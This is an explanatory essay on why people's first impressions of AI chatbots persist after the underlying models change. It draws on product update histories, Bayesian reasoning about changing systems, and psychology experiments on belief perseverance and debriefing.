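# How first impressions of AI capability persist after the models change

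## What it means for an impression to outlast the system it describes

The companies that run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini replace the underlying models several times a year but mostly keep the product names. Users form a view of how capable or reliable a chatbot is from a handful of early attempts, or from stories about other people's attempts. This first impression can last after the model it describes has been replaced.

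In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who formerly held senior AI posts at Tesla and at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued on X that this had happened to a lot of people. He said many had last tried ChatGPT at some point in the previous year, and had used the free version. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, they based their opinion on its silly mistakes and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Other people were paying for the strongest models and using them professionally for programming, mathematics and research, and Karpathy thought the two groups were misunderstanding each other.

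Karpathy's example was Advanced Voice Mode, which let people speak to ChatGPT. It would "fumble the dumbest questions in your Instagram's reels" while OpenAI's best paid coding model spent an hour restructuring an entire code base. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about language models, explained that voice mode ran on a model from the GPT-4o era. Users who asked for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data stops, got the answer April 2024. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT's model menu in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, but people who pressed the voice button in April still reached a model of that generation. Willison thought many of them would not guess this, because the AI they can talk to feels like it should be the smartest one.

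Recent gains in AI models are largest in programming and mathematics. The Decoder explains that developers train models by rewarding successful attempts, and a computer can check whether code passes its tests far more easily than anyone can score an essay. Someone who pays for the best model but uses it for letters and general advice may therefore be right to see little change.

Karpathy wrote that people tried the free tier and gave the experience too much weight. He offered no survey or usage data and relied on posts in his feed. Axios' *The three realities of AI* makes a stronger claim, that many people let a single session define their view.

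### One name, many models

ChatGPT is the product through which people use a model, the trained program that produces the answers. OpenAI can change the model without changing anything else the user sees. When it withdrew the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, it moved existing conversations to newer models, so a person who reopened an old chat continued with a different model. In May it replaced everyone's default model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) calls the "daily driver" of hundreds of millions of people. Three weeks later it changed the replacement's style and quality but kept the name GPT-5.5 Instant.

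Price adds to the confusion, because free users usually get a smaller or older model, or limited use of the better one. When GPT-6 reached ChatGPT in October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* listed a model called Sol for the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and one called Luna for the Free and Go plans, with the stronger Astra behind a "Pro" option. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from the end of that month, lists GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go users, so the two pages conflict on which generation free users were getting.

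Even a paying user could use two models under one name in an afternoon. During the GPT-5.5 period, a Plus subscriber could send 160 messages in three hours, after which, OpenAI explained, the chat switched to a "mini" version until the limit reset. The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quoted in February, put the share of users who do not pay at 90% or more.

A silent update is a change to a running system made without notifying its users. OpenAI's updates are silent in a weak sense, since the company lists many of them on a page that users have to look for. A regression is a change, sometimes accidental, that makes a running system worse at something it used to do well. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time on two settings because users seemed to prefer faster answers. By mistake, it also reduced the "Extended" setting, which people choose when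 they want more thought, and it restored that setting on 4 February.

Claude Code, the programming assistant made by Anthropic, had a longer bad spell that spring. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* the company traced a month of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March engineers lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to cut waiting times. They reversed this on 7 April.
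- On 26 March they shipped a change that should have cleared the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and Claude kept losing track of why it had done things. They fixed it on 10 April.
- On 16 April they added an instruction to keep text short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

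The models had not changed. The fault was in the product built around them, and customers who used Anthropic's API were unaffected. Because the changes reached different users on different dates, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the early complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problem at first.

A widespread feeling of decline is weaker evidence than a log like this. Walker (2026), in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, reported a poll on the website Android Authority in which over 60% of more than 1,200 votes were that Gemini had got worse in recent months, or just under 65% excluding people who did not use it. But the voters selected themselves, after a run of complaints on Reddit, and the poll did not test Gemini's answers. Google may have degraded something, or the voters may have begun asking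 harder questions.

### Whether to drive to the car wash

Early in 2026, a riddle circulated online that asked whether a person who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model once, forcing a choice between "walk" and "drive", and then repeated it ten times per model. By Wunderlich's own count, 11 of the 53 models answered correctly on the single run, and only 5 were right every time. GPT-5 was right 7 times out of 10.

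Capability is what a system can do at its best, and GPT-5 at its best answers this question correctly. Reliability is how often it does so in ordinary use. GPT-5 was right in seven of ten tries, so its estimated reliability is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 90%. OpenAI has sometimes used a stricter measure, "4/4 reliability", which counts a question as solved only if the model gets it right on all four attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that is right 70% of the time passes that test about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

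The gap between capability and reliability matters for first impressions because most people ask only once. Suppose GPT-5 solves the riddle 70% of the time. If a hundred people each ask it once, about seventy will see it succeed and about thirty will see it fail, even though they all used the same system, and the failures make better anecdotes.

Suppose a researcher asks one of the thirty how confident she is that GPT-5 will get such a question right, and she marks 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. That mark is her trust, meaning her stated or felt confidence that the system will help. Her reliance, which some researchers call "dependence", is how often she uses the system or follows its advice. Calibration is how closely her trust or reliance matches the system's actual reliability, and her trust is about 50 points too low. Trust and reliance can differ, since she may keep using the chatbot because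 nothing else is available, and a colleague who marks 90 may still check every answer.

People shouldn't aim to accept a model's answers at the same rate that the model is right. A person who can't tell GPT-5's good answers from its bad ones, and who accepts its choice 70% of the time and otherwise picks the opposite, is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Always accepting would give 70%, which is GPT-5's own accuracy. Good reliance depends on knowing when to accept, which is harder to learn from a few encounters than an overall score.

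### Three beliefs that look alike

Belief perseverance means holding a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. For example, a man sees a screenshot of a chatbot giving a foolish answer, learns that the screenshot is a forgery, and still thinks a little less of the chatbot. To demonstrate perseverance, an experimenter has to give people some evidence, discredit it completely, and compare their beliefs with those of people who never saw it. Any remaining difference is perseverance, which psychologists have found in laboratory studies since the 1970s.

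An outdated belief was based on sound evidence, but the system has since changed. In July 2026 Willison (2026) recalled having mostly given up on ChatGPT's voice mode because its old, weak model was a limited brainstorming partner. That was a fair judgement of the product at the time. On 8 July OpenAI replaced the model. According to *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the new one passes harder questions to GPT-5.5, though free users got a "mini" version of the voice model itself. By September voice mode could use GPT-6 Astra, depending on the plan. Anyone who still held the old opinion by then had an outdated belief, as did anyone still repeating Karpathy's example, which had stayed accurate for about three months. Willison learned of the change early through preview access, but someone who has stopped using a feature and gets no such invitation sees nothing that would correct the belief.

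To show that a belief about an AI system is outdated, a researcher needs to know when the person formed it, which version was running then, and how the old and new versions perform on the same tasks. This evidence doesn't explain why the belief persists. The simplest explanation is that the person has never used the new version. An experimenter can test this by having her use it alongside people who have never used an earlier one. If her view soon matches theirs, her belief persisted because she hadn't used the new version. If a gap remains after equal experience, her first impression is still affecting her judgment.

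People also generalize from one system to "AI" as a whole, even when their evidence is current. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics on social media treated the car wash riddle as confirmation that AI was not so intelligent after all. Someone who opens the free version of ChatGPT this morning and draws a conclusion about AI in general has up-to-date evidence, but only about one system. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning people to a weaker or a stronger system, then asking them to rate systems they have not used. If people given the stronger system rate the unseen systems higher, the belief has spread. Some generalizing is reasonable, since 42 of Wunderlich's 53 models made the same mistake on the single run, but it becomes an error when it goes further than the similarity between systems supports.

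Karpathy's complaint about time concerns outdated beliefs, and his complaint about price concerns beliefs that spread from the free version to the paid ones. Neither is belief perseverance, because a session with the free version is good evidence about the free version. Trying again corrects an outdated belief, but a person who tries again on the free version will learn what it can do now and may go on underrating the paid versions.

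The complaint about price is also the older of the two. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, made it in a December 2023 remark that Willison reposted. In a show of hands, almost everyone in an audience had used the free ChatGPT and almost no one had used GPT-4. The GPT-4 family, which free users lacked in 2023, included the weak model used for voice by 2026.

### Which way the error runs

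An outdated belief can underrate a system that has improved or overrate one that has got worse. People could underrate the voice mode after July 2026, for example, if they still judged it by earlier versions. A programmer could overrate Claude Code by learning in February how much its work needed checking, then checking only that much through March and early April, when it needed more. Underrating a system can mean forgoing its help or failing to prepare for what others will do with it, while overrating one can mean accepting wrong answers. The definitions don't imply that the two errors are equally common or persistent. A programmer whose code breaks has a sign that something has changed, but someone who has stopped using a system does not.

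The persistence of first impressions is a hypothesis, and a low opinion of AI is not enough to establish it. Evans interpreted the same light use differently. If people use ChatGPT only once or twice a week and have no use for it on most days, it has made little difference to them, and talk of a "capability gap" looked to Evans like a way for OpenAI to avoid admitting that it lacked clear product-market fit. On this interpretation, casual users have correctly judged the product's value to them. Besides "doubters" who still think of glitchy chatbots, Axios describes "resisters" who understand AI, think they know where it is headed and want no part of it. Their opposition is not evidence of whether they underrate what the systems can do.

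The hypothesis that first impressions persist can be tested by comparing two people with the same recent experience of a system, only one of whom first used a much worse version. If the hypothesis is right, that person should still rate the system lower or use it less. If the two rate and use the system alike, then opinions of AI stay out of date because people lack recent experience, and the early encounter has no separate effect.

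## How far a careful observer should revise a belief about a changing system

A person who rates a chatbot poorly because she once used a worse version may be reasoning soundly. Old evidence about a system that may have changed is still some evidence, and how much it should count depends on how likely the system is to have changed.

Suppose a user gives a chatbot 20 tasks and it completes 10 of them. The company then updates the model, and the chatbot completes 19 of her next 20. How confident should she be that it will complete the 41st?

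### Counting the same forty tasks

Suppose the observer starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for the chatbot, which statisticians call a uniform Beta prior. Her estimate of the success rate is then the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of tasks plus two. After 10 successes in the first 20 tasks, her estimate is 11/22, or 0.50.

If she assumes the chatbot never changes, all forty tasks count equally. She has seen 29 successes and 11 failures, so her estimate is 30/42, about 0.71.

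If she thinks the chatbot may change at any time, she can give older tasks less weight, for example by giving each task 0.9 times the weight of the one after it. The latest task then counts as 1, the one before as 0.9, and the one before that as 0.81. The last 20 tasks have a total weight of 8.78, and the first 20 have 1.07. If the successes are spread evenly within each batch, the second batch contributes 0.95 × 8.78 = 8.35 successes and the first contributes 0.5 × 1.07 = 0.53. The imaginary success and failure shrink to about 0.015 each. Her estimate is 8.89/9.88, or 0.90. It would be 0.84 if the one recent failure came on the last task and 0.93 if it came right after the update.

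A user who knows about the update and thinks it replaced everything can discard the old record and start again, which gives an estimate of 20/22, or 0.91. A user who gave up after the first 20 tasks still has an estimate of 0.50.

The forty results are also evidence about whether the success rate changed at the update. They are about 58 times as probable if it changed (with any new rate equally likely) as if it stayed the same. If the user had thought beforehand that only one update in ten makes a real difference to her kind of task, she should now be about 87% sure that this one did. Weighting the two estimates by these probabilities, 0.91 if the rate changed and 0.71 if it didn't, gives 0.88, so even someone sceptical of updates should end up close to the people who let old evidence fade.

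### What the order of the evidence should do

Now reverse the history, so that the chatbot gets 19 of 20 right and then, after a bad update, 10 of 20.

| How the user counts | Bad first, then good | Good first, then bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumes a fixed system | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Weights each task 0.9 times the next | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Starts again at the update | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Stops after the first 20 tasks | 0.50 | 0.91 |

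If two people see the same results from an AI system in opposite orders, the order should make no difference to their estimates of its ability if they assume the system is fixed. If they allow for change, they should give later results more weight, so the person who saw the bad results first should end up with the higher estimate. Neither assumption is a reason to give the early results the most weight.

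To test whether people give early evidence too much weight, an experimenter can show two groups the same results in opposite orders, make sure everyone sees all of them, and ask for a final estimate. If the group that saw the bad results first gives a lower estimate, early results have counted for more than late ones. A careful observer would normally weight all the results equally or give more weight to recent ones. There are exceptions, such as a user who has good reason to think the later results came from a temporary fault, but an experimenter can rule those out.

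The test is lenient. Someone who has seen an obvious update and still ends at 0.71 passes, even though she underrates the chatbot by about 0.2.

Comparing her with a newcomer who has used only the new version is a stricter test but harder to interpret. The newcomer would be at 0.91 after the same 20 tasks. The gap of 0.2 between them looks like a lingering first impression, but the older user could have reached her estimate by counting all her results correctly and assuming that the system had not changed. She would need another 156 tasks at a 95% success rate to reach 0.90. Whether she gives the early evidence too much weight depends on whether she had reason to expect a change.

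### How well people detect a change

In ordinary use, nobody marks when a model changes, and a run of good answers may come from a better model or from luck. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied this kind of problem in three experiments at the University of Chicago. A computer drew balls from an urn of mostly red balls, and before each draw it might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. The researchers told participants what was in each urn and how likely a switch was, so their judgments could be compared with a correct answer.

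In the first experiment, 40 people watched 18 sequences of ten balls and, after each ball, estimated the probability that the draws had switched from one urn to another. The urns ranged from noisy (60% of one colour) to precise (90%), and the chance of a switch before each draw ranged from 2% to 20%. After a blue ball, a sign of change, the typical estimate rose by 0.084 when it should have risen by 0.158. People under-reacted in 11 of the 12 combinations of urn and switching chance. The shortfall was largest when switches were common and the urns were precise, where the estimate rose by 0.116 instead of 0.231. When switches were rare and the urns were noisy, it rose by 0.022 instead of 0.056.

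Random error could produce some of this, because a person who should answer 1 can only guess too low. So in the second experiment, with 32 people, Massey and Wu chose sequences for which the correct final answer was about the same (0.4, 0.5 or 0.6) regardless of the urns and the chance of a switch. People still overestimated the chance of a switch when switches were rare and the balls were a noisy signal, and underestimated it when switches were common and the balls were a precise signal. Of the 32 people, 29 showed this pattern in most comparisons.

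In the third experiment, 50 students bet on the colour of the next ball, earning nine cents for each correct guess. This time they over-reacted overall, changing their prediction on 16.1% of draws when the ideal was 11.3%. But the pattern across conditions was the same. On average, students first bet on blue when the chance that a switch had happened was only 0.11 in the most stable and noisy condition, but 0.90 in the most unstable and precise one.

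Massey and Wu use the term "system neglect" for people's tendency to respond mainly to the latest signal and give too little weight to how often the system changes and how informative its signals are. Whether people under-react overall seems to depend on the task, since the first and third experiments gave different results. The robust finding is that people under-react more when the system changes often and its signals are precise than when it is stable and its signals are noisy.

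The rate of change a chatbot user faces depends on how often she uses the chatbot. If an important update comes every 60 days, someone who gives it 20 tasks a day faces a change about once in 1,200 tasks, while someone who tries it once a month faces one roughly every second time. System neglect would then make heavy users too quick to think that the model has got worse after a few bad answers, and occasional users too slow to notice that it has changed. This is an extrapolation, since both rates are outside the range Massey and Wu tested, their subjects knew the odds, and nobody tells chatbot users how often an update will matter to them.

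Their urns were also symmetrical, so a red ball was as informative as a blue one. In the chatbot example, a failure is more informative than a success. A failure is ten times as likely from the 50% version as from the 95% version, while a success is only 1.9 times as likely from the 95% version as from the 50% version. One failure is therefore about as strong a sign of decline as three or four successes in a row are of improvement. On average, evidence accumulates about 1.7 times as fast when the chatbot gets worse as when it gets better. With these success rates, a careful observer who keeps using the system will notice a regression sooner than an improvement.

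### When a bad start stops the evidence

The example so far assumes that the user sees all forty results. But whether people keep trying depends on what they have already seen. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called the consequence the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove won't sit on a cold one either. They offered it as an explanation of why people and organisations look risk-averse and resistant to change, without assuming that they are cautious by temperament.

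Take a chatbot that completes 70% of tasks and never changes, and a large number of people who each try it three times:

1. About 22% of them see at most one success, through bad luck. On average they think it works 29% of the time.
2. About 34% see three successes out of three and think it always works.
3. The unlucky ones stop using it. Their estimate is wrong and nothing will correct it.
4. Everyone else carries on. The people who overrated the chatbot meet its failures, and their estimates come down towards 70%.

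In the end, 78% of people estimate the chatbot's success rate correctly and 22% estimate it far too low, so the average estimate is about 0.61, even though nobody has misread any evidence. People who overrated the chatbot kept using it and corrected their estimates, but people who underrated it stopped using it and couldn't correct theirs. If an update then raises the success rate to 95%, only the people who stayed will learn about it.

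Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that trying something less after a bad start is enough to bias beliefs about it downward, even if people don't stop completely. In his example, the payoffs average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average was positive and only one more if it was negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an estimate that is too low. This happens because the later samples dilute early good luck more than early bad luck. A learner whose first two samples average +1 ends at 1/6 on average, while one whose first two average −1 ends at −2/3. The bias reverses for anyone who samples more after a bad start, such as a tester who investigates only the failures.

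Giving more weight to recent results doesn't remove the bias. Denrell proved the same result for a learner who moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome, which is how the user with the 0.9 weights updates (her fraction is 0.1). Ideal Bayesian learners do better in that their beliefs are right on average, provided they start with a correct idea of how good such systems generally are. But when that prior and the payoffs both follow a bell curve, more than half of these learners still end up below the average, and a smaller number of more enthusiastic ones balance them out. A survey could therefore find that most people rate a system below average even if everyone had reasoned perfectly.

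The strength of the effect in real people is less clear. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students in Kyoto choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always gave 3 points. The other gave 4 points 80% of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. The students saw only the result of the button they pressed. They pressed the better button 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment by other researchers with the same payoffs. Three students pressed it exactly once, and two never tried it. Fujikawa concluded that earlier work had underrated the hot stove effect, but this conclusion rests on comparing different groups of people, and the effect can't explain why two students never tried the better button, since they had no bad experience with it.

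The hot stove effect may be weaker when the options change. Biele, Erev and Ert ran two experiments of this kind in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems* and found that, contrary to the effect, the typical participant did not learn to avoid the risky option. Perhaps people are readier to go back to an option when they know it can change. If so, chatbot users would also be readier to try again, but only if they know that the model has changed.

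### Why overtrust can persist too

The hot stove argument's implication that overtrust corrects itself holds only if the user finds out when the system is wrong. A programmer usually does because the code crashes, but someone who asks for a summary of a report she hasn't read may never know.

Suppose the user whose chatbot fell from 19 correct answers in 20 to 10 in 20 notices only one wrong answer in five. She catches two of the ten errors after the update, so her own record shows 18 successes out of 20. Whether she assumes a fixed system or lets old tasks fade, her estimate is 0.90, though the chatbot is now wrong half the time. Continued use has given her more evidence, but that evidence is unreliable and may become more so, because someone who trusts a system more is likely to check it less.

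People who underrate a system lack results from it, so it helps them to see what it would have produced, for example by watching a colleague use it. People who overrate a system may have results without knowing which are wrong, so it helps them to find out. This matters when interpreting experiments with automated aids whose reliability changes, because participants who are told after every trial whether the aid was right are much more likely to correct their overtrust than people in ordinary use.

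### When to try again

A simple rule for someone who has given up on a system is to try it again when the chance that it has improved, multiplied by the total gain if it has, is worth more than the time and money the test would take.

Suppose a better version would save the user 2 minutes on each of 50 tasks, or 100 minutes in all, and a test takes 5 minutes. If she thinks there is a 30% chance of such an improvement, the expected saving is 0.3 × 100 = 30 minutes, six times as long as the test takes. The test would be worth running at any probability above 5%.

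The rule assumes that the test gives the right answer, but a single task is a poor test because the old version, at 50%, would pass it half the time. If she tries five tasks and goes back only if at least four succeed, she will accept the improved 95% version 98% of the time and the old version 19% of the time. Suppose that after a wrong acceptance she loses 2 minutes on each of the 50 tasks, which is pessimistic because she would probably notice sooner. Her expected gain is then 29 minutes, minus 13 for wrong acceptances and 5 for the test, which leaves 11 minutes.

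By the same rule, testing isn't worth the time for some people. Someone with only five such tasks stands to gain 10 minutes from an improvement, so a 5-minute test is worthwhile only if the chance of improvement is above one half. If that chance starts at zero and rises each month by 10% of its remaining distance from 1, she should wait seven months (1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52). An occasional user whose belief is six months out of date may therefore be using her time well.

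People don't seem to explore in quite this way. Teodorescu and Erev, in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, found that people's willingness to try new options followed the most frequent outcome of trying them. With a 0.3 chance of improvement, most retests disappoint, so people who go by the usual result will test too seldom, even though retesting is well worth doing on average.

The rule covers only the user's own time. A teacher setting an essay, or an official writing rules for AI, needs to know what the systems can do even if she would never use one, so a test is worth much more to her than the minutes it saves. The rule also applies in reverse. Someone who already relies on a system should check its work more closely when the chance that it has got worse, multiplied by the harm from the mistakes she would otherwise miss, outweighs the effort of checking.

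### When it is reasonable to keep an old belief

There are two good reasons to be slow to revise a belief. Checking takes time, which the retesting rule already allows for, and reports of progress are unreliable. Companies announce nearly every release as an improvement, so an announcement is weak evidence of one. Suppose a company claims progress on 90% of the releases that would help a certain user and on 70% of those that wouldn't. If she began with a 0.30 probability that a new release would help her, the claim should raise it to about 0.36. She is right not to be impressed by the announcement, but her probability is still far above her break-even point of 0.05, so she should spend the five minutes testing the release.

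A more general defence comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1986), in *Change in View*. His argument starts from memory. People forget why they believe most of what they believe, and he thought they were right to, because keeping every reason would fill the mind with things it has no use for. He contrasted two theories of when to give up a belief. On the foundations theory, a person must keep track of her original reasons and drop any belief that has lost them. As hardly anyone can do this, the theory implies that people should abandon most of their beliefs. Harman preferred what he called the coherence theory, on which a person may keep a belief until she has a particular reason to give it up. (Forgetting the reasons may also explain why some beliefs survive after their evidence has been discredited.)

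On this view, someone who believes that chatbots make up references but can't remember where she got the idea can reasonably keep believing it. Feldman (1989), reviewing the book, objected that a person who has lost her original reasons often has new ones. He no longer knew how he had learned that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York, but he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right and that nobody had corrected him lately. He thought he would be unjustified in believing that next Sunday would be sunny without a forecast or a similar track record.

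Harman argued that a method of revising beliefs can't be the rational one if it is too hard for people. Millgram (1991) replied in *Harman's Hardness Arguments* that this doesn't follow, and that Harman's own method is probably harder, since working out how coherent a whole system of beliefs is may be impossible for any computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* adds that saving effort is a practical reason for keeping a belief and doesn't make the belief more likely to be true.

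Feldman's reply seems the most useful one for AI. His belief about the governor was safe because governors seldom change and the news reports it when they do. Beliefs about what a chatbot can't do often become false within a year or two, and for someone who has stopped using chatbots, not having seen such a belief contradicted is weak evidence that it's still true. She most needs to remember when she formed the belief, which people tend to forget.

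Harman's worry about clutter is also less serious here than it looks, because the user with the 0.9 weights doesn't need to remember forty tasks. She keeps one number and moves it a tenth of the way towards each new result. But this number doesn't change when she stops using the chatbot, because old results lose weight only as new ones arrive. To fix this, she also has to reduce their weight as time passes.

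The user who quit after the chatbot succeeded on 10 of 20 tasks could say at the time that its success rate was probably between 0.30 and 0.70. After a year of updates that she hasn't followed, her best guess might still be 0.50, but the range should have widened to almost the whole scale from 0 to 1. She can reasonably decide not to go back to it if a test isn't worth her time, but she no longer has good reason to be sure that it would fail.

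## Experiments on beliefs that survive the loss of their evidence

It is usually hard to say how far new evidence should move a person's belief. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) pointed out in *Perseverance of Social Theories* that the answer is easy when all the evidence that led someone to a belief turns out to be fictitious, because the belief should then return to where it was before. Psychologists who study belief perseverance build their experiments around this case.

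### False scores and invented firefighters

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked young women to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, a task that was new to them. The researchers told some that they had done well and others that they had done badly, then admitted that they had assigned the scores at random in advance. The women understood and accepted this, but those told they had done well still rated their ability higher, and expected to do better in future, than those told they had done badly.

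Researchers who deceive participants normally tell them the truth at the end, in what psychologists call a debriefing. Ross and colleagues took their measurements after the debriefing. At that point both groups know that their scores meant nothing, and the scores were assigned at random, so the groups should rate themselves alike on average.

The two experiments involved 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. In the second, other participants watched a woman take the test and overheard her debriefing, and they also held on to their impressions of her ability. This is relevant to AI because many people's first impression of a chatbot comes from somebody else's bad experience with it.

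The researchers also compared two kinds of debriefing. An "outcome" debriefing explained only that the scores were false, and much of the effect remained. A "process" debriefing also discussed perseverance itself, and this generally removed the women's false beliefs about themselves.

Anderson and colleagues asked whether the same thing happens with beliefs about the world, even when the evidence is thin. Sixty Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, along with the answers each had supposedly given on a test of whether he preferred risky or cautious choices. The successful firefighter preferred risk in the version half the students read, and caution in the other version. Every student then wrote a page explaining the relationship between risk preference and success. Ten other students served as controls and read no cases.

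Two-thirds of the 60 then got a written debriefing. It explained that the researchers had invented either the firefighters' success or their answers, that other students had read cases showing the opposite, and that the researchers themselves did not know the true relationship. Finally, all 70 students answered three sets of questions, giving their own opinion:

- What percentage of risky choices would good and poor firefighters make? The score is the first figure minus the second.
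- Would each of four new trainees succeed? The score runs from −4 to 4, and is positive if the student predicted success for risk-takers.
- What percentage of risky choices would good and poor firefighters make on five new test questions?

| Cases the students read | Debriefing | Students | Risky choices, good minus poor | New trainees | New test questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk-taker succeeds | No | 10 | 51.8 | 1.4 | 41.8 |
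| Risk-taker succeeds | Yes | 20 | 36.0 | 1.1 | 31.7 |
| None (controls) | – | 10 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 19.4 |
| Cautious man succeeds | Yes | 20 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −5.5 |
| Cautious man succeeds | No | 10 | −14.2 | −2.0 | −10.9 |

After the debriefing, the two groups ended up on opposite sides of the controls, though they should have matched them. On the first measure, the gap between students who had read opposite cases was 66.0 points without a debriefing and 37.3 points with one, so 57% of it remained. On the other two measures, about 71% remained.

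Anderson and colleagues concluded that the beliefs had "survived virtually intact", partly because the drop after debriefing was not statistically significant. But with only 10 or 20 students in a group, a real drop of a third could easily fail to reach significance. Their second experiment, with 60 more students, found a significant drop. A fairer summary is that debriefing removed a good part of the belief but not all of it.

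The second experiment also tested whether writing an explanation makes the belief last longer. Without a debriefing, the gap on the first measure was 111.4 points. Among debriefed students, it was 74.3 points if they had written an explanation first and 53.5 if they had not. For the new trainees, the gap was 5.2 without a debriefing, 3.8 after an explanation and a debriefing, and 0.8 after a debriefing alone. The last gap was too small to distinguish from zero. So explaining mattered most when students judged particular people. The effect of explaining was significant when the researchers combined the three measures, but not on the first measure alone.

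The students seem to have believed the debriefing. When the researchers interviewed them afterwards, all could describe it accurately and none suspected that it was another trick. They still thought that the relationship they had read about happened to be the true one. Several worried that the experiment would fail for the other group. One student, who had read about the successful risk-taker, said "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative."

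Anderson and colleagues accepted that a student could have a good reason to keep the belief. Reading the cases might have led her to think of something true, for instance that rescuing people from a burning building takes a willingness to run risks. But a student in the other group could just as sensibly think that rash trainees get people killed. Chance decided which thought each student had, and the relationship between risk-taking and success as a firefighter cannot be both more positive and more negative than the students originally believed.

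### Why the belief stays

Anderson and colleagues propose that people explain what they see, and that the explanation then no longer depends on the evidence. Once a student has worked out why brave firefighters succeed, the reasoning still seems sound after the student learns that the two firefighters were fictional. In the first experiment, students who had written down a general principle of this kind held on to the belief more strongly after the debriefing than students who had only restated what the two cases showed. In the second experiment, the same pattern was weaker and not significant.

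In *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*, Anderson and New propose more broadly that what a person believes may depend on how easily the arguments for each side come to mind. Explaining a relationship makes one side's arguments easy to recall, and a debriefing doesn't supply any for the other side. This account suggests asking people to explain why the opposite might be true, a remedy Anderson and colleagues had already proposed in 1980.

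In *The Transparency of Denial*, Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff (1985) reported a result that is hard to explain with either account. They told some participants before the test that the score they would get would be false, but these people still rated themselves in line with it. Someone who knows in advance that a score is meaningless has no reason to explain it or to look for arguments that support it. Perhaps people do so anyway, out of habit, or perhaps hearing a claim has some lasting effect on what people believe, even when they are told it is false.

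Research on a related effect suggests another reason beliefs survive the loss of their evidence. In a typical experiment, people read that a warehouse where someone had carelessly stored flammable materials caught fire. Even after a later message retracts the detail about the materials, many readers still mention them when asked why the fire spread so quickly. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024) distinguishes it from belief perseverance. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes one explanation, which is that the retraction leaves the story with no cause for the fire, and people may prefer a complete but wrong story to an incomplete one. If the retraction supplies another cause, such as arson, the effect can disappear.

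These accounts are compatible, and the one based on explanation has the best support. People who have explained a false result, or who need it to make sense of something else, give it up more slowly than people who only heard it.

### How much of the belief survives a correction

*Debunking* (2017), a meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues, combined 52 effects from studies of 6,878 people. It measured effects in standard deviations so that studies with different scales could be compared. False information moved people's beliefs by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, and corrections moved them back by 1.14 to 1.33. People who had received a correction still differed by 0.75 to 1.06 from people who had never seen the false information. That is about a third of the original effect, though the fraction is rough because the three figures did not all come from the same studies. As expected from the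 firefighter experiments, more of the belief persisted when people had come up with their own reasons for it.

How much of a false belief survives also depends on what the correction contains. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, showed 439 students a video of a theft, then gave them a memory test. For about half the students, the questions contained two false details: a woman's grey jacket was called red, and the stolen wallet was called a camera. Some students got no debriefing, and some got a typical one, which explained that the test had contained misinformation but not which details were false. Others got an enhanced debriefing, which explained how such memory errors happen and identified the camera, but not the jacket, as false.

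About a week later the students took the memory test again. Of those who had originally fallen for the camera, 76% still chose it after no debriefing, 65% after the typical one and 18% after the enhanced one. For the jacket, which no debriefing named, the figures were 77%, 78% and 74%. So neither a warning that something was false nor a lesson on how memory goes wrong did much unless it named the error. This is weaker evidence of perseverance than it may look, because a student who had only heard that the test contained some false information had no way of knowing that the jacket was part of it.

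Other studies have found that thorough debriefing removes most of the false belief. In *Unringing the bell* (2024), 52% of participants believed in an event that had never happened. That share fell to 6.8% straight after the debriefing and was 8% among those who answered again three days later. In *Debriefing works* (2023), people read fake news stories and then received a detailed debriefing. A week later, they found those stories less believable than fake stories they had not seen before. Some still remembered the events in the stories but no longer believed in them. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* (2024) reports that standard debriefings were especially likely to fail on partisan content. Beliefs returned to their starting point when the researchers gave full corrections and made participants affirm that the content was false.

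The evidence is mixed for impressions of people, which are perhaps the closest match to impressions of a chatbot. Mickelberg and colleagues ran three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read 27 statements about a man named John, most of them dull. One was that he had done something bad, and in some groups a later statement retracted it. Participants then rated John's likeability from 1 to 7.

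- When the statement said that John had kicked his dog in the head, he lost 1.51 points. After the retraction he was still 0.31 points below a John who had never had the accusation against him.
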